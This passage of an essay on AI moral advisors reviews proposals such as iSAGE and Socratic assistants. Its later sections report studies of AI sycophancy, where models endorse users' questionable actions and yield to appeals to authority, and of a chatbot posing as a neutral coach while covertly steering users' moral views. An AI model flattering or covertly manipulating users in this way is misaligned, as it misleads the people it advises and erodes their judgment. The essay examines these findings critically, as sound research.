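According to Liu and colleagues, blame depends mainly on whether a person caused the harm, whether they intended or could control it, and how bad it was, while praise depends mainly on motive. A driver who kills a child because he glanced at his phone gets a great deal of blame, although he had no bad motive. A millionaire who pays for a hospital wing to impress his friends gets little praise, however many lives the wing saves. Liu and colleagues explain the difference by function, since blame serves retribution and praise builds relationships. Yet people generally believe that praise and blame do, or should, mirror each other. If a user asked an advisor to help her apply one standard to both, the advice would undermine these functions.

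The evidence they cite comes from individual experiments and theoretical papers, not a pooled analysis like Rehren's, so the list of factors may well change. But even if the list is right, the asymmetry isn't a case of shifting values. Someone who always blames by harm and control and always praises by motive is consistent, and a fixed framework could have one rule for blame and another for praise. The finding does show that people can misdescribe their own values. This is a problem for an advisor that asks users to type in their principles, but less so for one that infers them from users' answers about cases, as Giubilini and Savulescu suggest for people with no moral theory.

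### Sartre's young man

Liu and colleagues also make an existentialist version of the objection, taken from Jean-Paul Sartre. A young man is torn between going to fight in a war for a greater cause and staying at home with his mother, who lives only for him. He could ask a priest, but he knows roughly what each priest would say, so by choosing one he has already partly chosen the answer. In Sartre's words, "to choose an adviser is nevertheless to commit oneself by that choice". When the advice comes, he still has to decide whether to take it.

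Suppose the young man enters 0.7 for his mother and 0.6 for the cause, and each option fully serves one and does nothing for the other. Under the scoring formula, the advisor will tell him to stay at home. But he had no such numbers before he sat down, and he made the decision by entering them. This supports the claim that people construct some values as they choose, at least when the considerations are evenly balanced and the choice will shape the rest of their lives. The claim is much less convincing for someone who has avoided battery eggs for twenty years and wants to know which box to buy.

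Sartre's argument also gives no reason to prefer an advisor that adapts, because it is about who is responsible for a choice and applies equally to every advisor. If a machine had studied the young man all his life and predicted that he would stay, it would leave him in the same position as the priest did, because he would still have to decide whether to act on the prediction.

### Whether the variation is a defect

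The fact that people's priorities vary doesn't show that they should. Liu and colleagues claim in support that flexibility is vital for dealing with new situations, and this has some merit. Crockett suggests that looking ahead works best for simple decisions, while learned rules help when the consequences are too uncertain or complex to work out. But a useful capacity isn't useful in every case. Fear, for example, protects people from danger, but some people fear harmless things. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, participants adapted sensibly to the consequences they saw, but the researchers had assigned those consequences at random, so the two groups ended up with different moral convictions by chance.

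*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists several ways in which preferences change: adaptation, drift, learning, reflection and volition. An advisor has good reason to follow a change that came from reflection, such as deciding, after months of thought, that animal suffering matters. It has less reason to follow adaptation, in which people come to want only what is available to them, as when a woman who has always done more than her share of the housework stops thinking that fairness at home matters. The paper also suggests that AI systems could try to infer what people would come to want if they thought harder about what they value. The inferred values could change over time without following every passing priority.

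There is probably no unbiased moment for entering values, but that proves less than Liu and colleagues need, because some moments are better than others and people can answer at more than one. Suppose Ruth's steady weight for family is 0.8 and any single answer is typically off by 0.2 in either direction. If the errors are independent, the average of 16 answers is typically off by only 0.2 ÷ √16, or 0.05. Averaging won't remove an error that pushes every answer the same way, such as one caused by a leading question, but the designer can vary the wording.

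This only works if there is a steady weight to find. Liu and colleagues call the values a user enters a "noisy snapshot", which suggests that there is one, but in their one-page summary of the paper they deny that there are any true moral values to refer to. If there are none, 0.8 is just the average of 16 things Ruth happened to say. If the weights are real but noisy, her answers should cluster around the same point from month to month and from one wording to another, whereas if she constructs the weights afresh each time, her answers should vary with the circumstances. Testing this requires measuring how much people's moral choices change on repetition.

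A user may also have a stable wish to be consistent, even if her priorities shift. Liu and colleagues consider this possibility but argue that consistency isn't feasible, because the instability comes from how brains represent values, and that people's wishes about their own values are no less biased than the values themselves. But someone can want her decisions to be steadier than her feelings, and act on that wish, without changing how her brain represents values. A manager who knows that she is harsher before lunch can put off disciplinary meetings until the afternoon. If she asks an advisor to hold her to what she said last week, the advisor respects her values by not adapting when her priorities shift.

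The objection is still right that people hold competing values, that experience and wording can shift their judgments, and that they settle some priorities only when they have to choose. So values entered once and never revisited will sometimes misrepresent the user, particularly after a bereavement, a new job or a change of heart. That doesn't mean the advisor should follow every departure from the entered values. When Ruth books the flight in autumn, the advisor can't tell from her old settings whether she has changed her mind or is acting against values she still holds. It would need to ask her or know a good deal more about her.

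## Learning a person's priorities from their own record

Giubilini and Savulescu later accepted much of this objection. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, which Savulescu co-wrote, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) argue that context and events change how much weight people give to a value, and that experience can change the values themselves. They count the advisor that Giubilini and Savulescu had proposed among the designs that fail to allow for these changes, because it relies on static values.

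They don't go as far as Liu and colleagues, who deny that there are any true moral values to refer to. They hold that a person has a fairly stable self in the short and medium term, which choices and circumstances reshape over longer periods. An advisor can therefore learn about its user, provided it keeps updating what it has learned. *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (2024) similarly argues, on practical grounds, that designers can't accurately profile people's moral preferences in advance, but that AI might infer them continuously.

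The proposed advisor, iSAGE (individualized System for Applied Guidance in Ethics), would be a personalised language model, meaning one that developers have trained on, or given, material by and about a single person. The proposal is theoretical, and the paper states that it remains uncertain whether language models can give this kind of guidance.

### Inferring values from conduct

Giubilini and colleagues draw on an account of self-knowledge that the philosopher Quassim Cassam defends. On this account, people often work out what they value from evidence, much as they would work out what a friend values, although most people assume they know their own values by introspection. The evidence includes their past choices, feelings and imaginings. For example, a man may believe that money matters little to him and then notice that he has left three jobs he liked for better pay, a pattern his wife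 may have noticed years earlier.

Memory is a poor source of evidence about past choices, because people tend to recall them in ways that flatter themselves. A dated record would correct some of this bias. The argument assumes only that conduct sometimes reveals values that introspection misses, so it doesn't rule out using introspection too.

A record might even help with Klincewicz's John, whose settings for fairness are sincere but hide his racism. An advisor that also had his messages about earlier incidents could show him whom he had stood up for and whom he hadn't.

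But the same conduct can have more than one explanation, as with Ruth's plane ticket and Flora's roast beef. Written material can help to tell these explanations apart. If Flora wrote to a friend that evening that she was annoyed with herself, she probably gave in to temptation.

### How iSAGE would work

The user would start by choosing a corpus, the material the model learns from. Giubilini and colleagues suggest written reflections on ethical topics, social media posts, answers to ethical questionnaires, and transcripts of conversations about moral dilemmas. They would also allow recordings of speech and records of behaviour, such as which videos the person watches. Connections to email, financial accounts and fitness trackers could keep the material up to date. Because users pick the corpus, they may leave out episodes they are ashamed of, and the model would learn the same flattering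 picture of them that they remember. Automatic collection would reduce this problem but give users less control.

A developer would then fine-tune an existing language model on the corpus, which means continuing its training so that its parameters fit this person's material. The model would keep the general knowledge from its original training. The person's priorities would be spread across its parameters, mixed with other traits such as her spelling habits and taste in films, rather than stored as a list of weights like the one in Savulescu and Maslen's proposal.

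If Ruth asks whether to fly to her dying mother, iSAGE might answer that the kind of person who made her past choices puts family ahead of the climate, and would therefore probably go. It would also show its confidence level and list the factors behind the answer, with the weight of each. Ruth could accept or reject the answer. Giubilini and colleagues think even rejecting it would add to her self-knowledge, because she would have to consider whether the description fitted her.

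An answer of this form is a prediction of what someone with Ruth's history would probably do, but she wanted to know what she should do. The difference matters most to people who want to change. If someone who has always avoided confrontation asked whether to challenge a bullying manager, she would learn only that a person like her keeps quiet.

Giubilini and colleagues reply that iSAGE would also help users reflect on who they want to be. It could draw on a second model built from the work of someone the user admires, such as a favourite moral philosopher. Researchers had already trained a model on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings, with convincing results. iSAGE might also forecast how the user's priorities would shift after a major life event, though they call this highly speculative. They don't explain how to weigh who the user has been against who the user hopes to become.

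### The case of Alex

Their main example is Alex, who cares deeply about family and loyalty. She calls her parents every week and visits them every holiday, until a new job brings long hours and frequent travel. iSAGE detects from her calendar and email that her visits are becoming less frequent, alerts her, and suggests scheduling video calls before her next trips. It also shows her that career and success have come to outweigh family and loyalty in her priorities over the past year, so that she can decide whether she wants this change.

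Giubilini and colleagues present these as two useful services, but they rest on competing explanations of much the same evidence. If Alex values her family as much as ever but isn't acting on it, reminders to call help her live by her own standards. If her career now matters more to her, the reminders push her toward priorities she no longer has. She may also have taken the job to pay for her parents' care, in which case her priorities never changed, and she sees her parents less because she is acting on those priorities.

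The same difficulty affects any rule for updating her priorities. Suppose that an advisor, unlike iSAGE, kept an explicit weight for family and corrected it every month with a rule like the one for model-free learning:

new weight = old weight + learning rate × (weight suggested by this month's conduct − old weight)

Alex's weight starts at 0.8, and in the new job she behaves like someone whose weight is 0.4. (The numbers are invented.)

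| Learning rate | Weight after 3 months | Weight after 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

If the long hours are only a three-month rush, the faster rule has already moved halfway towards priorities Alex doesn't hold. If her priorities really have changed, the slower rule will take almost three years to get halfway to the new ones. Neither rule suits both cases, and the advisor can't determine from the visits alone which case applies.

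### What an adaptive advisor needs

Ruth's and Alex's cases suggest that any advisor that follows a person's changing priorities must have:

1. A representation of those priorities, since otherwise its advice would be the same for everyone.
2. Recognition of the kind of situation, because Ruth weighs family differently when her mother is dying.
3. A rule for updating the priorities as evidence comes in.
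4. A way to tell a change of mind from a lapse, without which no updating rule will be right for Alex.
5. The ability to ask, because conduct often leaves that question open.
6. Limits, because a cruel person's record would otherwise lead to advice on how to be cruel.
7. Reasons that the user can inspect, because any of these parts can go wrong and the user may be the only one in a position to notice.

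Fine-tuning would give iSAGE a representation of priorities, and its stated factors and confidence would give the user reasons they could inspect. However, a language model generates its explanation as text, just as it generates the advice, so the weights it lists for those factors may not be the ones that produced the advice.

iSAGE would keep collecting new data and looking for patterns over time, but Giubilini and colleagues don't say how much weight to give an old choice relative to a recent one. iSAGE shows Alex the discrepancy, and she decides whether it is a lapse or a change of mind. This is sensible, but the next piece of advice depends on her decision, so the system needs that information. A language model can ask her for it, but in the proposal the user asks the questions.

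Giubilini and colleagues set no limits on iSAGE like the moral filters in the earlier advisor. It would presumably keep whatever limits the developer trained into the underlying model.

Their largest assumption is that the model will recognise the situation. The changes they describe mostly happen over months and years, as Alex's do, whereas Ruth's weights shift because her mother is dying. If no one close to her has died before, her record contains nothing comparable. The model would have to rely on what it learned in its original training about how people generally behave when a parent is dying, and it might present that as a finding about Ruth. In *Cognitive Digital Twins*, Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026) warn against treating a pattern in a group as a fact about one of its members. The model would probably be right about Ruth but wrong about her brother Daniel, who prefers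 to say goodbye by video.

### Systems built since

Researchers have since worked on several of these parts separately. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tested whether a language model can infer values from ordinary conversation. Twenty people chatted for about a month with a friendly chatbot called Day, sending it an average of about 160 messages each. Day's instructions did not mention values. A language model then used each person's conversations to fill in a standard 57-question values survey on their behalf. Its scores agreed moderately with the participants' own (a rank correlation of about 0.58). They matched exactly 30% of the time and came within one point, on a six-point scale, 64% of the time.

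Some of the model's errors show how inferring priorities from a record can go wrong. One man had rated the security of his country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2 because the subject had never come up. After reading the model's explanation, he began to doubt his own answer and said he just didn't think about it. A woman who had rated caring for nature 5 also got a 2, but she thought this was fair because she cared a lot and did little about it. iSAGE is meant to point out this sort of gap, whereas a system that simply stored the 2 would have recorded that she didn't care.

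Yun and colleagues also had a model answer questions about values, such as what the wealthy owe to society, as if it were each participant. One version used the participant's conversations and another used their survey scores. Participants rated the answers without knowing which version had produced them. On a scale from 0 (not like me at all) to 100 (very much like me), the conversation version averaged 77, the survey version 73, and a version with random values 51. The sample was small, and the ratings reflect tone of voice as well as views. Still, a month of conversation did only slightly better than 19 scores from the participants' own survey answers, which gives some support for asking people directly. The study did not test what happens when priorities change, where a record ought to have the advantage. Richer records may also do better, since *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025)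 cites models built from interviews that predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers.

*AI YOU Town* (2026) describes a prototype of a personal AI twin that offers a partial remedy for the error about national security. The prototype treats the traits it infers as uncertain and returns nothing when it has little evidence.

Another design lets priorities vary with the situation. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) gives each user an "ethical profile" with a separate ranking of considerations for each context. In its example, a user called Alice ranks people with health conditions first and anyone with a small child second. Users can enter a profile when they register, or the robot can adapt a default profile over time or learn one from feedback. Ruth could have one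 ranking for holidays and another for a parent's last days. The rankings are partial, so she could also leave two considerations unranked relative to each other. But someone has to decide what the contexts are, and a situation that fits none of them has no ranking.

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a system that asks a user what she means by a value. She names the value, such as respectfulness, looks at varied examples of an AI agent's behaviour, and explains why each one is or isn't respectful. This is meant to make her reflect, so she may revise what she means by the word as she goes. Once her idea of it has settled, the system refines its model with further examples, focusing on those it is unsure about. A language model then uses the whole conversation to classify new behaviour. It only gives a yes or no about one value, so it can't weigh values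 against each other, such as fairness against friendship.

*The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026) compares several characters a moral assistant could adopt, including a Socratic questioner and a "Guardian Angel", and concludes that the best one depends on the context. But if a user is at risk of suicide or self-harm, the assistant must stop challenging her and direct her to crisis help, whatever she prefers.

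### An advisor built on reflective equilibrium

In *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, Kim and Ahn (2026) built a complete working advisor called CREA. It follows a 20-step procedure based on reflective equilibrium and on Jean Piaget's theory of how people revise their thinking when something doesn't fit. The steps are divided among language-model agents with different roles. One agent makes an intuitive judgment about the dilemma and compares it with ethical principles. If they agree, the system goes almost straight to a final review. If they conflict, another agent looks for alternatives and scores the considerations for and against each candidate judgment. The system adopts a candidate if its supporting score exceeds its opposing score by at least 30 points, and otherwise makes further adjustments. In the fuller versions, models from five companies contribute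 at five of the steps. The fullest version can also look up ethical principles and its own past cases.

Kim and Ahn ran each of four versions 500 times across 20 dilemmas and had the same five models score the results out of 5. Dividing the work among agents did not improve the advice. Adding the other companies' models slightly raised the score for how well the advice was justified, from 4.66 to 4.79. The fullest version took almost four times as long as a single model doing all 20 steps and received almost the same overall score. It did better on justification but worse on following the procedure. Kim and Ahn attribute the lower procedure score largely to having scored the versions differently on that measure.

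These scores are weak evidence of the advice's quality, because the models graded their own work. In an earlier study of the same procedure with single models, five human experts gave an average rating of 3.85, compared with 4.25 from the models.

CREA also reaches its own reflective equilibrium, whereas Giubilini and Savulescu wanted the user to reach one. It adjusts its own judgment and gives the user the result. Its archive contains its own past deliberations, and neither its models nor its norms change as it runs. It can therefore adapt to the dilemma, but it would have no basis for advising Ruth and Daniel differently if they described the same facts in the same words. Kim and Ahn have not yet tested whether its advice helps people reason better.

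### Whether the portrait changes the person

An advisor that learns from people may also change them. Giubilini and colleagues credit an anonymous reviewer with the worry that iSAGE could override people's authority over themselves and become a self-fulfilling prophecy. In *AI 'can stunt the skills necessary for independent self-creation'*, Leuenberger describes how this could happen with recommendation systems. A system recommends what suits its profile of you, which makes you more likely to think and act in line with that profile, and over time you come to match it. She adds that designers could instead build systems that broaden people's horizons, although existing ones don't work like that.

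Bonagiri and colleagues describe the same loop operating through data. In their example, a designer's AI twin, which writes messages for her, predicts that she prefers conciliatory language and rewrites her replies to match. Her colleagues come to see her as conciliatory, and the rewritten replies become part of the data used to represent her in future. Alex could enter a similar loop. If she learns from iSAGE that career now matters more to her than family, she might skip the next visit because she accepts that description of herself, and the next update would confirm it.

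Experiments since 2024 make this worry more serious. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), users rated how wrong an immoral event was, then had five minutes to discuss it with a chatbot. The chatbot presented itself as a neutral coach but was instructed to shift the rating by asking questions and drawing comparisons. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) also reports that chatbots can influence people's moral views. iSAGE would not be instructed to persuade anyone, but if it learned from a user's later conversations, it could treat its own influence as the user's own reflection. A model trained on the conversations in *Who's in Charge?*, where some users adopted a chatbot's verdicts, would record the chatbot's advice as those users' values.

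Giubilini and colleagues offer no specific reply to the reviewer, but their general safeguard is that users can see the reasons for the advice and reject it. This safeguard seems weak, since a fluent explanation was enough to unsettle the man who doubted his own view of national security. The case for iSAGE also makes disagreement harder to interpret, because it assumes that people can be wrong about their own values and that their conduct may be better evidence. If Alex objects that she still puts family first, the system could treat this as a correction or as the self-deception it was built to reveal. Bonagiri and colleagues describe a therapist who takes the second view and treats a patient's disagreement with his AI model as a symptom the model had predicted.

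### Confidence, measurement and privacy

Accurate portraits could do harm too. Giubilini and colleagues imagine an environmentalist who learns from iSAGE that he has fallen well short of his own standards and gives up on the cause. Users might also lose confidence in their ability to describe themselves, and with it some of their moral skill. Giubilini and colleagues reply only that designers need to think about how iSAGE delivers such news. That might be enough for the environmentalist, who could hear about his progress along with his failures. It would help less with the loss of skill, which Leuenberger thinks comes from relying on the system at all. People who constantly let AI choose for them, on this view, may forget how to choose for themselves.

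Giubilini and colleagues also raise three objections from the literature on people who track their lives with data, but leave them for others to discuss. Users may attend only to what the system can measure, treat becoming a better person as a game to win, or come to see moral improvement as a purely individual responsibility even where institutions need to change. The limits of measurement also affect what the system infers about a person. Alex's calendar shows how often she visits her parents but not how much she worries about them on the plane. Bonagiri and colleagues give the example of a system that correctly predicts missed appointments but attributes them to low motivation, when the cause is unreliable transport. Improving the predictions wouldn't expose this mistake, because they are already correct.

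To protect privacy, Giubilini and colleagues would make iSAGE voluntary, require informed consent for each type of data, and run the model on the user's own device or on a dedicated secure system. This would keep the data away from the companies that provide general chatbots. In Yun and colleagues' study, 17 of the 20 participants were concerned about companies using such technology. These measures wouldn't protect everyone in the record, though. Alex's emails include messages from her parents, who have not consented. Privacy also conflicts with accuracy, because the bank statements and private messages that would make the portrait more faithful are the most sensitive material.

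Giubilini and colleagues call iSAGE a "digital ethical twin". Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026) argue in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* that no current personalised language model is a twin in any plausible sense, and that the metaphor fosters misplaced trust. Bonagiri and colleagues keep the term but would give people the right to know when a system is modelling them, to inspect and contest what it infers, and to retire the model. Someone who has just left a marriage or a religion might want to retire hers, because most of her record would describe a person she no longer wants to be.

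## Whether an advisor should follow a person's priorities or question them

An advisor that learns from a person's record still aims to identify that person's priorities correctly. Lara thinks this is the wrong aim, however well the advisor achieves it.

Suppose Owen hasn't spoken to his sister since she sold their late father's house against his wishes. He is getting married and asks an advisor whether to invite her. His record shows that he values loyalty. He has stood by friends in trouble and dropped people who let him down, and he has never written that he regrets it. An advisor that has learned his priorities will tell him not to invite her. This advice will reflect his priorities accurately, but it won't help him decide whether selling the house was disloyal or whether loyalty should count for so much.

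Lara holds that people decide autonomously when they have examined their values and made them their own, and have the self-control to act on them. The advisor Savulescu and Maslen proposed takes its values from the user but does the reasoning itself, and the user only accepts or rejects the result. Owen doesn't need to understand how the advice follows from loyalty, so Lara expects him to decide no better without the advisor than he did before using it. He is also unlikely to revise his values, because people rarely do and a supposedly reliable computer has just based its advice on them. Savulescu and Maslen conceded that their system might encourage deference more than deep reflection.

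Unlike the earlier objections, which concerned advisors that misjudge people's priorities, this one gets stronger as the advisor gets more accurate. The more accurately an advisor reflects Owen's priorities, the less reason it gives him to reconsider them.

But Lara's argument assumes that the advisor's job is to improve the user's judgment. Ruth, whose mother is dying a long flight away, wants help with a decision tonight and may not need a lesson. And if how other people are treated matters most, it matters less whether the user or the advisor did the reasoning. Liu and colleagues criticize such advisors but accept that the advisors are least controversial from a utilitarian point of view. So Lara's argument shows that following people's priorities won't make them better judges, which is a problem only for advisors offered as a way to improve people's judgment.

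### What a Socratic assistant asks

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), Lara and Deckers proposed an alternative assistant that would question users about their moral decisions, much as Socrates questioned people about virtues such as courage until they saw the flaws in their own definitions. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) reproduces some of its sample questions. Besides asking about the user's wording and contradictions, the assistant would ask what makes them think something, whether that is their last reason, and whether they realise that a claim has no scientific basis.

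The user first proposes an answer, and the assistant examines it by four standards. If Owen says he won't invite his sister, it might ask:

- whether she sold the house to pay debts he didn't know about (fidelity to the facts)
- whether "disloyal" covers someone who broke a promise for a good reason (clear concepts)
- why he forgave a friend who did much the same (sound logic)
- what he makes of the positions that the main ethical theories take on forgiveness (ethical understanding)

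It would also watch for conditions that impair judgment, such as lack of sleep, and suggest how to carry out a decision. Lara's 2021 version, SocrAI, adds cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what someone else thinks and feels without necessarily wanting to help them. Virtual reality would put the user in the other person's position. To limit bias, the user would take on a role, such as an executor with bills to pay, rather than a particular personality.

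SocrAI gives no verdict because users are supposed to learn to reach their own, and this also makes it easier to design. A system that recommends actions has to rank loyalty against forgiveness when they conflict, whereas clear concepts and good evidence rarely do. Lara would let SocrAI learn from experience how to question people. It might learn, for example, that following a vague argument to its end works better than pointing out the vagueness at once. He sees little danger in this because SocrAI has no moral conclusion to get wrong, but the danger depends on how success is defined during learning. If success means that users come back, SocrAI will learn to ask questions they find comfortable.

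Lara admits that many users won't enjoy being questioned. In Plato's early dialogues, the people Socrates questions often become tense and hostile. Lara hopes that users will tolerate it if the assistant doesn't promote a doctrine, but he concludes that only those who already value an examined life will take part. This is a serious limit, because Klincewicz's John, who sincerely values fairness but doesn't apply it to Chinese people, needs the questions more than most and would probably stop using the assistant.

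### Instruction and inspiration

Landes and colleagues explain their objection to moral advisors that give verdicts by comparing two ways Sonja could learn from Rahij that it is raining. He can tell her and have her take his word for it, which relies on deference, or he can point at the window so that she sees for herself, which relies on what they call inspiration. They argue that a moral advisor should be an "inspiration machine" and not an "authority machine".

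Critics of moral deference give three reasons for avoiding it. First, people need to understand why an act is wrong, not just that it is, to handle new cases. Second, they owe it to their community to use their own judgment, because if everyone defers, nobody will notice when the authority is mistaken. Third, virtue takes practice, and without it people may suffer moral deskilling, the loss of moral abilities through disuse.

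The evidence for deskilling is mostly by analogy. Landes and colleagues cite research that links habitual GPS use to worse spatial memory, but they do not compare people's moral judgment before and after using an advisor. The analogy is plausible for someone who hands over every hard choice, as some users in *Who's in Charge?* seemed to. It is weaker for others, because a driver who always uses GPS gets almost no practice at navigating, while someone who asks a chatbot about a wedding list still has to deal with colleagues, children and neighbours all day. Researchers could test for deskilling directly by taking the advisor away and seeing whether people judge new cases better or worse than those who never had one.

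Asking questions isn't enough to make an advisor inspiring. "Are you sure you want the steak?" can be a disguised instruction, while a flat statement can make someone think if they treat it as something to test. Even a source that is wrong or joking can inspire. In another of the paper's examples, Rahij teases Sonja, as he always does, about having botched her statistics, and she realises that she has. Whether an advisor inspires depends on the user's attitude, which designers can influence but not control. The user has to see the advisor as worth listening to without feeling that they should obey it.

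An advisor can learn a person's priorities and still question them, which weakens the contrast between following and questioning. Landes and colleagues count iSAGE as an inspiration machine because, although it learns its user's values, its purpose is to prompt reflection. An advisor that knows Owen forgave the friend can ask him a more specific question than one that has no information about him.

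### Whether the questions are neutral

Lara presents SocrAI as neutral about values because it tests only how people reason. But it applies the same standards to every person and case, so those standards are also a fixed framework, though one with less moral content than a list of weighted values.

The framework favours argument over emotion. Lara would give SocrAI no human or animal form and forbid it to imitate the user's feelings, so that it trains only intellectual abilities. Volkman and Gabriels reply that emotions have driven moral progress, and point to the anger and sense of injustice behind the American civil rights movement. They also describe the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's interviews about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, with contraception and full consent. Most interviewees condemned it, and many held to that view after failing to defend it. SocrAI would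 count that failure against them whether their view was a prejudice or a sound judgment whose reasons are hard to put into words, because the four standards can't distinguish between the two.

Lara also holds that moral values must be justifiable from an impersonal standpoint that gives everyone's beliefs and interests equal consideration. This requirement is a moral commitment, not a rule of reasoning. If the assistant asked Ruth for her final reason for flying home, she might say "because she's my mother". She could add that everyone may put their own mother first, which is an impersonal justification of a kind. But someone who believes that duties to parents need no such defence could fairly say that the assistant had taken a side by requiring one.

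Even well-formed questions can steer people, as those of the supposedly neutral coach did in the 2026 experiment on brief chatbot interactions.

These points refute the claim that the assistant is neutral, but they are a weaker objection to the assistant itself. Nearly everyone agrees that they should get their facts right and not contradict themselves, and Lara is probably correct that these demands alone rule out many moral positions. A designer could also remove the bias against emotion and have the assistant ask Owen what he is angry about.

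Volkman and Gabriels propose a set of AI mentors with different views, so that the set as a whole is neutral even though each mentor is not. They point out that the real Socrates had opinions and was "not a neutral librarian". The mentors, perhaps a virtual Epictetus and a virtual Confucius, would argue with one another and with the user, who would stay in charge like the editor of a book. Progress would be judged as teachers judge philosophy students, by the clarity, cogency, profundity and sensitivity of what the user contributes. Volkman and Gabriels accept that this approach makes moral decisions harder, and they think a moral advisor should do that.

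With enough mentors, though, one of them will agree with Owen. He can then choose his answer by choosing whom to ask, as Sartre's young man did with priests. The design helps only if he also has to hear the other mentors' replies.

### How following can turn into flattery

Liu and colleagues predicted that an advisor that learns from the advice its user accepts would do worse than leave the user unchanged. Because people tend to accept advice that fits their existing views, the advisor would increasingly offer advice that pleases them, until it provided what Liu and colleagues call "self-reinforcing cheerleading". They add that companies competing for users would have a commercial reason to let this happen.

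The arithmetic is simple. Suppose the advisor gives Owen either agreeable or unwelcome advice, and after each round makes each kind more common in proportion to how often he accepts it:

new odds of agreeable advice = old odds × (acceptance rate of agreeable advice ÷ acceptance rate of unwelcome advice)

Both kinds start out equally common, so the odds are 1 to 1. If Owen accepts 80% of agreeable advice and 40% of unwelcome advice, the odds double every round. After five rounds they are 32 to 1, and 97% of the advice is agreeable. A slight bias gets there too, only more slowly. With acceptance rates of 55% and 50%, agreeable advice makes up about 95% of the total after 30 rounds. (The numbers are invented.)

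This can happen even if nobody intends it and Owen isn't especially vain. The advisor records that he accepted the advice but not why, so it doesn't distinguish between accepting advice because it fits what he believes on reflection and accepting it because it excuses him. The result is sycophancy, which means agreeing with a view because the user holds it, whatever its merits.

The loop runs only if people reward agreeable advice and models respond to that reward. Studies from 2025 and 2026 provide evidence on both conditions.

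### Whether people reward agreement

The most direct evidence comes from Myra Cheng and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The 11 language models they tested endorsed users' actions 50% more often than human respondents did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. The team then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic responses became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the responses as better, trusted the AI more, and were more willing to use it again.

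Some of those participants may well have been in the right, but that can't explain the difference between the groups, which came from the chatbot's manner. A company that trained its advisor on ratings like these would reward it for giving advice that keeps Owen and his sister apart.

However, people also accept advice that differs from what they already think. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, tested how much advice changes moral choices and whether it matters that the advice comes from an AI. In the first of four studies, 1,168 people, mostly students, faced nine dilemmas. One group received a few sentences of advice written by ChatGPT and labelled as coming from an AI, another received the same sentences labelled as coming from a moral expert, and a third received no advice.

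Advice to follow a moral rule raised the odds that people did so by 75% when it was labeled as coming from an AI and by 78% when it was labeled as coming from an expert. For a typical participant and dilemma, that raises the chance of following the rule from about 42% to 56% or 57%. Advice to pursue the best overall outcome had no reliable effect. The advice had limited influence overall, since choices matched it about 55% of the time, compared with an expected 50% if it had no influence. Two of the eight dilemmas in the analysis weren't moral ones (one was about whether to take a train or a bus), so this is partly a study of advice in general.

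Wolff concludes that people use advice as a shortcut, whoever gives it. The equal influence of the two labels fits that conclusion, but it would also fit if people were persuaded by the reasons, which were identical under both labels. The finding supports worries about deskilling only if people were using the advice as a shortcut.

The fourth study is closer to Liu and colleagues' prediction, because participants made a choice before they got any advice. Most kept their choice when the advice opposed it. About a quarter switched when the advice favoured the altruistic option or the moral rule, but about a tenth did when it favoured self-interest or the best overall outcome. In the everyday dilemmas, opposing advice lowered the estimated chance of keeping a selfish choice from 93% to 76%, and of keeping an altruistic one from 97% to 95%.

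An advisor that learned from whether users accepted its advice would therefore get some reward for telling people to be less selfish. Park and colleagues' participants also often preferred an advisor that drew an unexpected conclusion from the participants' own values. These results suggest that the loop isn't inevitable, at least when the user has no grievance to defend. Flattery is most tempting when people discuss their own quarrels, as some of Cheng and colleagues' participants did, whereas Wolff's dilemmas were invented.

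Asking users to rate the advice wouldn't solve the problem. In Wolff's fourth study, how helpful people found the advice was the only factor tested that reliably predicted whether they followed it. A system trained on helpfulness ratings may therefore learn much the same thing as one trained on whether users accept its advice.

### Whether models give way

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested how nine language models respond to pressure without reasons. They asked each model 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two options, then repeated the questions with a note saying that experts, or most respondents, favoured one option. The notes had three strengths, the strongest citing "award-winning authorities". With variations in the instructions, this produced 972,000 responses.

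A good advisor should change its answer more often when pressed towards the right answer than when pressed towards a wrong one. The models did so on factual questions, where the strongest notes led them to correct 40.2% of their wrong answers and abandon 31.8% of their right ones. On moral questions, where "right" meant matching the benchmark's label, the figures were 36.8% and 37.1%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that the direction of moral pressure does not affect how often models change their answers.

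That conclusion goes further than the data allow. Before any pressure, the models matched the moral labels only 50.3% of the time, about what chance would produce. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the labels, its "right" and "wrong" answers are much the same kind of answer, and we would expect pressure to overturn both equally often. Kim and Flanigan found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis on questions where at least seven of the nine models agreed, but even there the answers matched the labels only about 51% of the time. This suggests a problem with the labels or the format of the questions, since the models agreed with one another but matched the labels no better than chance.

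A bare appeal to authority or numbers still overturned more than a third of the moral answers. The rate ranged from about 10% of "right" answers for Meta's Llama-3.1-70B to 68% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Having the models reason briefly before answering raised the average from 37.1% to 50.7%. Kim and Flanigan examined 250 written explanations from moral cases where a model had given in, and about four fifths of them incorporated the note's claim into the reasoning. Telling the models not to conform to outside opinion cut the rate to 16.3%, but they also accepted fewer helpful corrections.

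These models are well behind those in use in late 2026. The pressure on them came from supposed experts and majorities, not from the user, so the study measures a tendency related to sycophancy rather than sycophancy itself. Developers can also train against sycophancy, as Anthropic did when it halved Claude's excessive agreement in relationship guidance. None of these studies followed one advisor and one user for months, so the full loop that Liu and colleagues described remains a prediction, although there is now evidence for its separate parts.

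### Telling adaptation from flattery

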